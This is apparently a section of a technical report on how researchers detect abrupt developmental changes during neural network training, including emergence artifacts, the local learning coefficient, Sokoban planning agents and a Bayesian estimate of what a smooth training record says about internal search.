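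Suppose that a network has to produce answers of five digits, and that its loss per digit halves from each checkpoint to the next. If the loss per digit is L, the network gets each digit right with probability e^(−L). If errors on different digits are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability e^(−5L):

| Loss per digit | Digits right | Average number of wrong digits | Whole answers right |
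|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 20% | 4.0 | 0.03% |
| 0.8 | 45% | 2.8 | 1.8% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 1.6 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 0.9 | 37% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.5 | 61% |

The average number of wrong digits falls most at the beginning, while the exact-match score, which counts only answers with every digit right, hardly changes until the third checkpoint. A small test increases the contrast because the first checkpoint would almost certainly score zero on 100 questions. It would need about 30,000 questions to get ten right on average.

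Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on arithmetic problems with the GPT-3 family of models. When they counted wrong tokens instead of whole answers, the apparent jump became a smooth improvement. When they generated more test questions, even the smaller models scored above chance on whole answers. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, more than 92% of the abilities that an earlier list had labelled emergent appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores: exact match, and whether the model gave the correct multiple-choice option the highest probability. Finally, they deliberately produced a jump in a family of image networks. As the networks grew, their errors in reconstructing pictures shrank steadily, but the number of pictures with an error below a fixed threshold rose sharply.

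Schaeffer and colleagues stress that they do not claim language models cannot have emergent abilities. Their argument leaves open whether some jumps are real.

Later results suggest that some abrupt changes are real rather than artifacts of the measurement. The drops that Naidu and colleagues found were in the loss itself, which is continuous. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) addressed the question more directly in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. Under exact-match scoring, networks of the same size often fell into two clusters, one that could do the longer sums and one that could not. The two clusters remained when the researchers scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens. This score applies no threshold, so it cannot create a jump that way. They found the same in a language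 model answering multiple-choice questions, where the continuous score also separated some clusters that accuracy had merged.

Like the strict definition of search, exact-match scoring still has a use, because it shows when a network could first carry out whole plans.

### Checkpoints, time axes and averages

Researchers make three further choices that can change the shape of a curve even when they agree on the quantity to measure.

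How often researchers save checkpoints affects how abrupt learning looks. If Nanda and colleagues had saved their network only every 10,000 epochs, they would have found no circuit in the first checkpoint and a nearly complete one in the second. The restricted loss would have appeared to fall in a single step, although the circuit took 8,000 epochs to form. Saving every 1,000 epochs would have given them eight checkpoints from that period. Wide gaps can also hide a structure entirely. If it forms at step 12,000 and disappears by step 18,000, checkpoints at steps 10,000 and 20,000 will not contain it.

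The second choice is whether to plot time on a linear or a logarithmic axis. Suppose a score rises by 20 points with every tenfold increase in training, from 0 at step 1 to 100 at step 100,000. This is a straight line on a logarithmic axis. On a linear axis, the score reaches 80 in the first tenth of the plot and then flattens out, which looks like an early jump. Now suppose a score rises by one point every 1,000 steps. This is a straight line on a linear axis, but on a logarithmic axis 90 of its 100 points come in the last fifth of the plot, which looks like a late jump. Both axes are legitimate, so anyone who calls a change abrupt has to specify the axis. This report defines a developmental transition as a change that takes up a small part of training, which assumes a linear axis.

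The third choice is whether to average over training runs. Each run has a random seed, a number that determines its starting weights and the order of its data. Imagine 100 runs that each go from 10% to 90% accuracy in 500 steps, at times spread evenly between step 20,000 and step 80,000. Their average takes 48,000 steps to make the same climb, nearly a hundred times as long as any single run. The median instead stays near zero until half of the runs have jumped, then jumps at about step 50,000, even though only a few runs changed around that step. Plotting the runs separately avoids both problems.

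The spread in this example is realistic. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated the modular addition experiment with 40 seeds, and some runs learned to generalise thousands of epochs before others. They summarised each checkpoint with 14 statistics of its weights, such as their average size and variance, and fitted a hidden Markov model, which treats training as a sequence of moves between a few states. The fastest runs went directly from the first state to the one in which they generalised. Slower runs passed through one or two extra states, which Hu and colleagues call detours. The share of time a run spent in each state accounted for about 98% of the variation in how long the runs took, though this describes completed runs and doesn't forecast new ones.

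The variation came more from the training method than from the task. When the researchers added layer normalisation, which keeps activations at a standard scale, and used smaller batches, the networks learned modular addition about 30 times faster and all followed the same path. When they removed similar stabilising features from an image classifier that had previously behaved alike across seeds, its runs split into a faster group, averaging about 3,500 steps, and a slower group, averaging about 7,300.

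A hidden Markov model is also biased, because it divides every training run into discrete states. Hu and colleagues say the normal image classifier learned smoothly, but the hidden Markov model still divided its training into states. A change of state is therefore not evidence that learning changed abruptly.

Seeds can also affect whether a network learns something at all. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 networks of each size on their addition task. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. For example, if 40% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next, the most common result switches from failure to success, while the share of successful runs rises by only 20 points. The first successful runs did appear abruptly, at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer in experiments that varied the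 width. Both thresholds were well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so someone who trained one network of each size would probably have placed them too high.

In another of their experiments, the training data was consistent with two different rules for turning a statement into a question. Most of the six-layer networks learned the correct grammatical rule, but some learned the other one from the same kind of data. Developers usually train a very large model only once, so they can't tell from that run how typical its trajectory was or whether another random seed would have produced a different mechanism.

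### Measures that do not need a known mechanism

Restricted loss and probes work only if the researcher already knows what to look for. This seriously limits their use for detecting search, which could take many forms. The local learning coefficient requires less prior knowledge. In Elliott and colleagues' mouse experiment, the coefficient rose whenever regret dropped.

The coefficient measures how degenerate the loss landscape is around the current weights, meaning how freely the weights can change without affecting the loss. The volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the current loss shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε approaches zero, where λ is the coefficient. A weight adds 1/2 to λ if the loss grows with the square of any change in it, 1/4 if the loss grows with the fourth power, and nothing if the loss doesn't depend on it. A lower coefficient therefore means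 more freedom and, in effect, a simpler network. Researchers estimate the coefficient by disturbing the weights at random while pulling them back towards their current values, and measuring how much the loss rises on average. The theory assumes that the weights are at a local minimum of the loss, which is rarely true during training, and it is an open problem why the estimates still seem sensible.

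Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the coefficient in a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They treated each plateau in its curve as a boundary between two stages of training. Only then did they look for what had changed in each stage:

| Stage | Training steps | What they found |
|---|---|---|
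| 1 | 0–900 | The model learns which token usually follows the current one |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | It learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts to use their positions |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads start to form |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, and the model gets better at using earlier text |
| 5 | After 17,000 | No significant change |

The loss curve had no matching plateaus, so it would not have revealed these boundaries. The coefficient also fell during the third stage, which suggests that the model became simpler, though the researchers could not fully explain why.

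Most of the change happens gradually, during stages separated by brief plateaus. The fourth stage lasts as long as the first three combined. Even induction heads seem to form less abruptly in this experiment. The heads that later made up the circuit began passing information to one another in the second stage, before any measurable change in the model's output or in where its heads attended. Previous-token attention then increased through the third and fourth stages, and the induction heads formed in the fourth.

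The choice of time axis also matters, because Hoogland and colleagues looked for places where the curve is almost flat against the logarithm of training time. Only a perfectly flat stretch is sure to be flat on every time axis. If the coefficient rises by 0.001 per step, its slope against the natural logarithm of time is 1 at step 1,000 and 10 at step 10,000, so the same slow rise could count as a plateau early in training but not later.

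The same analysis was repeated on a much smaller transformer that had to work out a linear relationship from examples in its input. Between training steps 40,000 and 320,000, the coefficient fell markedly. Over the same steps, the network kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on inputs much larger than usual. A researcher who tracked only the loss on typical data would have seen steady improvement and missed the decline on large inputs.

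Hoogland and colleagues expect the method to show only large changes as separate stages, so a small search procedure inside a large model could form without producing a plateau. They also have not shown that changes in the coefficient cause the changes in structure or behaviour.

Measuring the coefficient for one component at a time may help. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) did this for each attention head in the same kind of two-layer language model. The curves for different heads were similar at first and then diverged, which a single curve for the whole network would not show. When the researchers grouped the curves by shape alone, the groups matched the types of head that they had identified by other methods, such as induction heads and heads that memorise common phrases.

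### Following individual features

Another approach is to compare the features a network has at different points in training. A crosscoder is a small network that learns to describe the activations of several checkpoints using one shared list of features. Researchers can use it to see which features appear at only one checkpoint and which persist.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies this method to Pythia models. One comparison covers a one-billion-parameter model after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. Early features often responded to particular tokens, while later ones responded to whole grammatical categories, such as nouns formed from verbs. Features kept changing in this way after accuracy had levelled off, whereas the quiet features formed before performance improved.

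Three checkpoints cannot show whether a grammatical feature formed abruptly or gradually, because almost all training falls between the second and third. A list of features also doesn't show how the network combines them, so a crosscoder might find a feature for a planned move without revealing whether the network compares that move with others.

The measures differ in what they can detect and in how much a researcher has to know before using them:

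| Measure | Change it can register | Change it can miss | Must the mechanism be known beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | A large improvement on many examples at once | Internal changes that do not yet help, improvements on rare examples, and small drops at different times | No |
| Exact-match accuracy | When whole answers start to be right | Steady improvement in the parts of an answer | No |
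| Score per token or step | Improvement before whole answers are right | Jumps that cancel out or blur together in the average | No |
| Loss divided by example or by direction in parameter space | Drops that the average conceals | Internal changes that do not affect the loss | No, but someone must interpret the groups |
| Restricted and excluded loss | The growth of one particular circuit | Any other mechanism | Yes, in detail |
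| Probe | When a particular piece of information becomes readable | Information that nobody looked for, and whether the network uses what it found | Partly: researchers must choose what to look for |
| Hidden Markov model of weight statistics | Different routes taken by different runs | Whether a change of state was abrupt | No |
| Local learning coefficient | Large reorganisations, including some that barely affect the loss | Small changes, and changes that offset one another | No, but someone must interpret the stages |
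| Coefficient for one component | When components start to develop differently | Changes spread thinly over many components | No, but researchers must choose the components |
| Crosscoder | Features that appear, persist or fade | Events between checkpoints, and how features work together | No, but someone must interpret the features |

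## What happened during training in networks later found to plan

Bush and colleagues applied two of these measures, probes and test scores, to a Sokoban agent while it was learning to plan. Few studies come as close to observing a planner form. The agent has the same basic design as the network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and makes three passes through its layers for each move.

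### Evidence that the agent uses its plans

The probes predict two things about every square of the board: whether the agent will step onto it again and from which direction, and whether the agent will push a box off it and in which direction. Each prediction has five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. Because "never" is the right answer for most squares, Bush and colleagues scored the probes with macro F1, which weights all five answers equally and has a maximum of 1. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, a summary of the work, reports that the probes scored above 0.8 for the agent's movements and above 0.86 for the boxes. Similar probes given only the board scored 0.2 and 0.25.

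To find out whether the agent relies on this information, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a longer one. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's "never" vector to the activations for squares on the short route, and a direction vector at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random vectors of similar size. They used 200 levels in which the agent itself had two routes and 200 in which a box did:

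| Layer edited | Agent takes the long route: probe's vectors | Random vectors | Box takes the long route: probe's vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results for the random vectors varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points across five attempts, so their averages are rough. The probe's vectors still did much better in every case, though the margin is smallest for boxes in the first layer.

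The agent also uses extra time to improve its plan. When Bush and colleagues forced it to stand still for the first five moves of an episode, it got 15 extra passes through its layers, during which its plan became a more accurate forecast of its later actions. In another set of levels, pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target blocks a corridor that has another box and target at its far end. The agent solved at least half of these levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but had to stand still for three moves to do as well when the corridor was 14 squares long. One would expect this if the agent traces a path back from the end of the corridor and detects the problem only when the path reaches the entrance.

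Without extra time, the agent solved none of 200 levels of the same kind. Writing the missing part of the plan into its activations let it solve some of them, still without extra time. Because the edits can improve its play as well as spoil it, they are less likely to work simply by disrupting the network.

### Fifty checkpoints from the first fifth of training

Bush and colleagues trained the agent for 250 million moves and saved it every million moves for the first 50 million. At each checkpoint they trained new probes and recorded three things:

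1. how well the probes could read the agent's future moves and pushes;
2. how much the plan improved over 15 extra passes;
3. how many of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the agent could solve with five moves of thinking time but not without it.

They report that the plan representations "largely emerge early on in training", and that the ability to refine a plan also appears early. Probe scores after 50 million moves were somewhat lower than the finished agent's, so the representations kept improving slightly.

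This establishes when the change happened, but not whether it was abrupt or gradual. Bush and colleagues do not classify it as either, and "early" could describe a steady climb over all 50 million moves or a jump between two neighbouring checkpoints.

The three measures improved over the same period. Checkpoints whose plans were easier to read also gained more levels from extra thinking time, whichever layer the researchers probed. This alone is weak evidence of a connection, because any two abilities that improve during training will correlate across checkpoints. The timing is more informative, because the agent began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once its plan representations were sufficiently formed. A partly formed plan may therefore have existed before it affected how many levels the agent solved. But the agent solves a level only if the whole plan works, so steady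 improvement in the plan could produce the same delay.

The probe scores at early checkpoints are hard to interpret because the probes predict what the agent itself will do. A newly initialised agent moves more or less at random, so nothing in its activations can predict where it will be in 20 moves. The scores must therefore rise as the agent's behaviour becomes more consistent, whether or not it is learning to plan. The improvement of the plan during thinking time is a better guide, because it compares the same agent before and after thinking.

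Second, the count of extra levels includes those the agent gains with thinking time but does not subtract those it loses. In a similar network, the agent solved 6.9% of levels only with six moves of thinking time and 2.2% only without it, for a net gain of about 4.6 points. An agent whose play varied for some other reason could appear to benefit from thinking time even if it lost as many levels as it gained.

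The record also has no checkpoints for the last 200 million moves apart from the finished agent, so it could not show a later reorganisation of the planner or a change in how it evaluates routes. Bush and colleagues edited plans only in the finished agent, so the checkpoints show when the agent came to represent its future moves, but not when those representations began to control its behaviour. Repeating the edits at all 50 checkpoints would show this.

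### The same design over two billion steps

Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, at the AI safety research organisation FAR AI, trained the same design for about 2 billion steps, eight times as long as Bush and colleagues did (*Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024). Their network took small colour pictures of the board as input, while Bush and colleagues' agent received a symbolic description. The two studies are not fully independent, because Garriga-Alonso worked on both.

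They measured the effect of planning as the share of levels the network solved with eight steps of thinking time minus the share it solved with none. They report that the network "rapidly acquires a strong planning effect by 70M environment steps". A later version of the paper adds that the effect grew a little more until 200 million steps, then stayed level on hard puzzles and slowly declined on medium ones.

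A blog post about the same work describes the training differently. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Pacing Outside the Box*, write that over 2 billion steps the network "gradually learned to plan ahead and solve puzzles effectively". The two descriptions are compatible, because success and the benefit from thinking time followed different courses. These are the success rates that Garriga-Alonso and colleagues report without thinking time:

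| Training steps | Ordinary levels solved | Medium levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95.4% | 47.9% |
| 500 million | 97.9% | 66.6% |
| 1 billion | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| 2 billion | 99.3% | 76.6% |

The benefit from extra thinking time had mostly developed by 70 million steps, but the network's success on medium levels rose by almost 29 points after the first 100 million. The learning therefore looks rapid when measured by the benefit from thinking time, but gradual when measured by success on medium levels.

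Whether a change looks like a transition also depends on the length of the run. Bush and colleagues' 50 checkpoints cover 20% of their run, but the same number of steps is 2.5% of the FAR AI run. If the benefit from thinking took 70 million steps to develop in both, it would look like a transition in the FAR AI run, where it would take up 3.5% of training, but not in Bush and colleagues' run, where it would take up 28%.

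The number of steps is only a rough measure of training progress. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues reduced the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, linearly from its starting value to a hundredth of it. The first 70 million steps account for about 7% of the learning rate summed over the whole run, twice their share of the steps. Changes late in the run may therefore look slow partly because the learning rate was lower.

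Comparing planning with something else the network learned avoids the choice of axis. By 100 million steps, the network solved 95.4% of ordinary levels and already had most of its planning effect. Planning therefore developed at about the time the network learned to play well. This doesn't fit the idea that the network relies on heuristics for most of training and search replaces them near the end. Heuristics could still have come before search within the early period.

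The coordination argument predicts a long wait before the rise. In this run, any wait must have been shorter than 70 million steps of play, or about 13,700 weight updates at 5,120 steps each. A plateau of several thousand updates, followed by a jump, could fit inside that period and still be "early". Evidence from inside the network narrows the window for one part of the planner, the suppression between directions, to the first 1% of training, which is still nearly 4,000 updates.

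### Why the benefit from thinking faded

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues explain the decline on medium levels as the result of the network learning to make its own thinking time, which is a better explanation than a loss of planning ability. Near the start of a level, the network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, despite the penalty for each move. Giving it six steps of thinking time eliminated about 75% of the circles that began in the first five steps. When the researchers replaced a circle with an equally long pause, the network then made the same moves for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of the levels.

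The plans also fit this explanation. On hard levels, the probe score for planned pushes was 51% when a circle began, compared with 68% at similar moments in other episodes. The score rose by 0.96 points per step during circles and by 0.60 points otherwise. So the network tends to walk in circles when its plan is poor, and the plan improves faster while it does. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also trained a network with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, and it stood still instead of making some of the circles. It still made others, so some circles are probably accidents.

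The benefit from extra thinking time fell while the network's play improved, so a fall in this measure does not show that planning has declined. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that the network gained less from being made to wait because it already took time when it needed it. They also speculate that it may have improved the heuristics it uses on easier levels.

The measure can also miss planning altogether. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained a ResNet, which has no recurrence, on the same levels. Probes predicted its future box moves about as well as they did the recurrent network's, scoring 84.5%. The ResNet's plan improved through the early and middle layers, and the network recomputed it at each move. Because the ResNet keeps nothing from one move to the next, extra thinking time can't improve its play, and a training record based on thinking time would show no planning at any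 checkpoint.

### Jumps that come from rewards

The clearest abrupt changes in a reinforcement-learning agent appeared in Elliott and colleagues' simulated mouse. However, heuristics could explain the mouse's movements, so the experiment does not show what happens when search forms.

Reinforcement learning also has a source of jumps that has nothing to do with combining parts. The agent generates its own training data, and if it earns a reward only when it succeeds, it learns little until it starts succeeding. Suppose that a single weight sets the probability p of success through a logistic function, and that success earns one point. As in the model of search taking over from heuristics, training then changes p at the rate

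dp/dt = p²(1 − p)².

An agent that starts with a 1% chance of success takes about 95 units of time to reach 10%, then 27 units to climb from 10% to 90%. If it starts at 0.1%, it takes about 1,000 units to reach 10%, but the climb to 90% still takes 27, less than 3% of the total. The success rate stays low for a long time and then rises suddenly, even though the agent has only one part to learn. An abrupt improvement in a reinforcement-learning agent is therefore not good evidence that several parts began working together.

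Elliott and colleagues' theory also has to account for the data's dependence on the agent. In ordinary statistics, the data stay the same while a researcher compares possible settings of the weights, but here each setting would have produced different episodes. Elliott and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the regret of each recorded episode by the ratio of the candidate agent's probability of producing it to that of the agent that did produce it. The environment contributes the same factor to both probabilities, so it cancels, and only the agents' choices matter. This correction lets them carry over the theory's prediction that learning moves from simple agents with high regret to more complex agents with low regret. The prediction concerns complexity in general, so a better set of heuristics could fulfil it as well as a planner could.

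Training in Sokoban depends less on complete success. The FAR AI network earned some reward for every box it put on a target, not only for finishing the level. Its training levels varied in difficulty, and easy ones were over-represented. An agent that could plan only one short push would have earned some reward. This may be why planning developed so early in these networks, but nobody has tested the explanation by training one with only the final reward, or only on hard levels.

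### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program whose neural network plays well even without its usual search program. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues found that the network looks ahead internally in some positions. Its activations on the squares of certain future moves were unusually important to its choice of next move, and some attention heads carried information from those squares to the squares of earlier moves. In positions where Leela found a single best line, a probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

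Bush and colleagues count the findings of Jenner and colleagues as evidence of look-ahead, but point out that the study does not investigate a wider ability to plan. A network can represent one good continuation without comparing it with others. Jenner and colleagues analysed a network that was already trained, so their evidence does not show when look-ahead formed.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, Thomas McGrath and colleagues used probes to find out when during training, and in which layers, AlphaZero's network came to represent concepts that human chess players use. But AlphaZero's designers wrote its search procedure themselves. The network suggests promising moves and evaluates positions, and a separate program builds the tree of possible continuations.

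This arrangement resembles Singh and colleagues' clamping experiment with induction heads, because some of the parts already work while the network learns the rest. AlphaZero's network has a working search program around it, so a better evaluation of positions is useful immediately. AlphaZero's record can show how a network learns to evaluate positions when the search is provided, but not how it would learn to do so if it also had to learn the search.

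Neither study tracks look-ahead itself across checkpoints. Leela's developers have released many networks from successive stages of training, so researchers should be able to apply Jenner and colleagues' tests to a series of them.

### Transformers trained to find paths

Networks that find paths through graphs are easier to study because researchers know exactly what the task requires. In 2024, Jannik Brinkmann and colleagues analyzed a small transformer that had learned to find paths in trees. They found a circuit that works backwards from the goal one step at a time. Like path-star networks that trace an arm from its end, this network can find the answer without comparing alternatives.

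The transformers in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, which Abulhair Saparov and colleagues released later that year, come closer to internal search. For each node, they build up a set of the nodes reachable from it, and every layer can merge sets from the layer before. With these sets, a network can choose a neighbour of the starting point whose set contains the goal. It then has candidates, a prediction for each and a test that picks between them, though the test is much simpler than evaluating how good different outcomes are.

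These two studies mainly explain how trained networks work. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, describe the course of training as well. They trained transformers with 1.6 million parameters on star-shaped graphs, and asked only for the first step towards the goal. Each network saw graphs of a single size, so it could not practise on easier ones. They describe two stages:

1. The network learns to name any neighbour of the starting node. This brings its accuracy up to that of a random choice between the arms, which is 25% with four arms.
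2. The network either finds a way to look ahead and reaches perfect accuracy on new graphs, or memorises its training graphs and stays at chance on new ones.

The order of the stages fits the view that a network learns the available heuristic before anything that requires coordination. More arms made the first stage longer, and with ten arms the networks never completed it. Longer arms caused failures in the second stage. The networks learned to look three steps ahead but not four, and adding layers or attention heads did not help.

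Xu and colleagues call the failure at four steps abrupt, but this describes how results change with arm length across separate training runs, not how quickly a successful network learned to look ahead. Training loss would also be a poor guide, because a late fall could mean either that the network learned to look ahead or that it memorised its examples instead. Distinguishing the two requires testing the network on new graphs.

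Xu and colleagues' evidence about the mechanism comes from networks examined after training. They measured the share of attention to the graph's connections that fell on the path to the goal. In networks that failed, this share was close to what an even spread would give, for example 0.25 with four arms and 0.10 with ten. In networks that succeeded with three or more arms, the share was much higher, and attention moved from the goal back to the start through successive layers. With two arms, even the successful networks spread their attention evenly. Xu and colleagues suggest that these networks might follow one arm and choose the other if the first does not reach the goal. That would involve considering an alternative, but they did not test whether it happens. Measuring attention at checkpoints during the second stage would show whether the backward movement develops before accuracy starts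 to rise.

Xu and colleagues also explain why their networks did so much worse than those of Saparov and colleagues, which could look at least 15 steps ahead with near-perfect accuracy. Saparov and colleagues trained their networks on a mix of easy and hard graphs. A longer path requires more repetitions of the same operation, so a network that has learned to look two steps ahead can extend the method to three. A network trained only on long paths has to learn the whole method at once.

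This is the best evidence from a search-like task that the training data can determine whether the coordination argument applies. The two studies use much the same task and kind of network, but only one uses a mixture of examples that gives partial credit. However, the studies also differ in other ways, such as the shape of their graphs.

Large language models showed a similar pattern when Xu and colleagues fine-tuned them on the task. Models trained on graphs that need six, seven or eight steps of look-ahead never did better than chance, but those trained on five steps succeeded and could then handle up to eight without further training. Failure to learn a task directly is therefore weak evidence that a network could not learn it from easier examples.

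*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) constructs a transformer with k layers that can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, and proves that gradient-based training on suitable worked examples can produce it. With eight layers, it can look 33 steps ahead, whereas Xu and colleagues' eight-layer networks reached three when trained on final answers alone. The tasks differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the size of the gap suggests that the difficulty lies more in learning the method than in having enough layers to run it.

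*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) shows that training a network to predict several tokens at once pushes it towards working backwards from the goal. The proof covers a simplified two-layer transformer that looks two steps ahead. It does not establish how long training takes, so it does not predict whether the backward method should appear after a plateau.

### Language models of different sizes

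Studies of latent planning, in which a language model prepares a later word without writing down a plan, have so far compared finished models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen use "emerges" to describe change with the number of parameters. They found that models often select a rhyme in advance when completing a couplet, but that even the larger ones seldom plan far ahead. When the researchers pushed models towards a chosen word in ordinary prose, the larger models prepared for it more. Ma and Rui probed for rhyme information, which also became readable as model size increased.

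These comparisons between finished models do not show when or how quickly a model learned to plan. The results would be the same whether it learned in the first 1% of training or the last 1%, suddenly or gradually. A smooth improvement with model size is also compatible with sudden jumps during training, if larger models jump earlier or a larger share of them jump.

A study of how planning develops during training would need a family of models with public checkpoints, such as Pythia or OLMo, and at least one model in it that plans. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* finds features for planned words with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into recognisable features. Features change during training, so each checkpoint might need its own autoencoder. Ma and Rui's method takes far less preparation, so it would be more practical for testing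 whether a model learns to represent a coming rhyme before the rhyme starts to affect what it writes.

### Systems with both kinds of evidence

To show how search forms, a study needs good evidence that the finished network searches and closely spaced measurements from its training. Most of the systems have only one of these:

| System | Evidence of search or planning | Training record | Shape of the change | What the record leaves out |
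|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban agent (Bush and colleagues) | Strong: readable plans, and edits that change behaviour | 50 checkpoints, with probes and thinking-time tests | Early; not classified as abrupt or gradual | Changes within a million moves, most of the last 80% of training, and when plans began to control behaviour |
| Sokoban networks trained for 2 billion steps (Garriga-Alonso and colleagues) | Strong: researchers have partly reverse-engineered the planner | Success and benefit from thinking time throughout; one internal mechanism | Rapid benefit by 3.5% of training, then slow change | How most of the planner's parts formed |
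| Simulated mouse (Elliott and colleagues) | None | Regret and learning coefficient throughout | Distinct stages with sharp changes | Whether the mouse compares alternatives at all |
| Leela Chess Zero | Good for look-ahead, weaker for comparing plans | None for look-ahead | Unknown | The whole of training |
| AlphaZero | Its designers wrote the search | Probes for chess concepts across training | Concerns concepts, not look-ahead | How a network would learn the search itself |
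| Path-finding transformers of Brinkmann and of Saparov | Good for the mechanism; only the second resembles search | The evidence about the mechanism comes from trained networks | Unknown for the mechanism | The order in which the parts formed |
| Star-graph transformers (Xu and colleagues) | Moderate for look-ahead, weak for comparing alternatives | Accuracy throughout training | Two stages: heuristic, then look-ahead or memorisation | Changes in attention during the second stage |
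| Language models (Hanna and Ameisen; Ma and Rui) | Partial: some prepare for a later word | None; the studies compare sizes | Unknown | The whole of training |

Bush and colleagues' Sokoban agent is the only network that meets this standard. A second would qualify if a record of behaviour over training were enough, but it plays the same game and has the same design.

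## What a smooth trajectory can and cannot rule out

If a developer trains a large predictor and finds no sudden change in any measurement during training, that is evidence against the predictor containing a search procedure. The strength of this evidence depends on how search tends to form and on whether the measurements would have detected it.

### How much a silent detector should change the estimate

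Treat the measurements as a detector that raises an alarm when it registers a transition. Four probabilities matter:

- p is the probability, before anyone looks at the record, that training produced internal search.
- a is the probability that search formed abruptly, if it formed at all.
- s is the detector's sensitivity, the probability that it raises an alarm when search forms abruptly.
- f is the false-alarm rate, the probability that it raises an alarm in a run that produced no search.

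By Bayes' rule, the probability of search after no alarm is

p(1 − as) / [p(1 − as) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

If p = 0.20, f = 0.10, a = 0.6 and s = 0.7, then search forms in 200 of 1,000 runs. It forms abruptly in 120 of those, and the detector catches 84. The other 116 runs with search are silent. The 800 runs without search produce 80 false alarms, and the remaining 720 are silent. Search is therefore present in 116 of the 836 silent runs, so a smooth record lowers its probability from 20% to about 14%. If a and s are both 0.95, the probability falls to about 3%.

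These values are only illustrative, because nobody has measured any of them for a large predictor. Keeping p and f the same and varying the other two gives these probabilities of search after no alarm:

| Probability that search forms abruptly (a) | s = 0.7 | s = 0.95 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 18% | 17% | 16% |
| 0.6 | 14% | 11% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 9% | 3% | 1% |

A better detector helps much only if a, the share of runs with search in which the search forms through a transition, is high. When a is 0.3, a smooth trajectory lowers the probability of search only from 20% to 16%, even with a perfect detector, because 70% of the runs with search have no transition to detect.

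People who disagree about whether search must form abruptly disagree about the value of a. Someone who accepts the strict form of the coordination argument will set a near 1, while someone who expects search to grow out of heuristics will set it much lower. The Sokoban records can't settle the value, because they come from one network design and show that planning developed early without showing how abruptly. The value probably depends on the training data, since path-finding transformers learned very differently from mixed examples than from hard ones alone. Someone evenly split between a = 0.1 and a = 0.95 should use the average, 0.525. With s = 0.95, the probability of search after a smooth record is then about 12%.

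The formula assumes that when search exists, only abrupt search can raise an alarm. In practice, something unrelated, such as the formation of induction heads, could raise one in any run. If these unrelated alarms are independent of search and equally common with and without it, a run with search stays silent with probability (1 − as)(1 − f). The factor (1 − f) then cancels, and the probability of search after no alarm becomes

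p(1 − as) / [p(1 − as) + (1 − p)].

The two results change only slightly, from 14% to 13% and from 3% to 2%. The false-alarm rate now affects how often the detector finds no transition, but not how much evidence that provides. In a large language model, a sensitive detector might almost always find a transition, because so many other things form during training.

### Testing the detector on networks that search

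Researchers can test a detector on positive controls, which are training runs that they know produced search. Suppose the detector catches all of ten independent controls. A detector that misses 26% of such runs would still catch all ten about 5% of the time, since 0.74^10 is about 0.05. At 95% confidence, the miss rate could therefore be as high as about 26%. Lowering this limit to 5% takes 59 controls without a miss, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. If the detector misses one control, the 5% limit takes 93 controls.

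Controls can also help with the dispute about a. The formula depends on a and s only through their product, which is the share of runs with search that raise an alarm because of it. If the controls are a fair sample of those runs, including any in which search formed gradually, researchers can measure this product directly without knowing a. With p = 0.20 and f = 0.10, ten controls without a miss would put the probability of search after a record with no alarm at no more than about 7%, using the 95% limit. With 59 controls and no misses, it would be no more than about 1%.

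This works only if researchers choose the control networks without looking at those networks' training records. If they found the searching networks by investigating jumps, the controls would include too many abrupt cases. They should also fix the alarm threshold in advance, because a threshold adjusted until it catches every control will look more reliable than it is. Finally, they need training runs that don't produce search. A detector that responds to any improvement in play would catch every Sokoban planner, and researchers would discover that it doesn't specifically detect search only by testing it on networks that learned to play by stored rules.

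At present, the best candidates for positive controls are small Sokoban networks. Researchers could train 59 of them from different random starts, but the resulting 5% limit would apply to that design and that game. There are several reasons to doubt that it would carry over to a large predictor of text:

- Planning affects most of what a Sokoban network does, so a change in planning shows up in its score. A text predictor might plan on only a few tokens, which would make the detector less sensitive.
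- A Sokoban network learns little besides Sokoban. In a large predictor, thousands of other skills improve at the same time and can hide the change.
- The Sokoban networks reuse their layers and learn from rewards. A transformer that learns from text does neither, so it may build a different kind of search in a different order.
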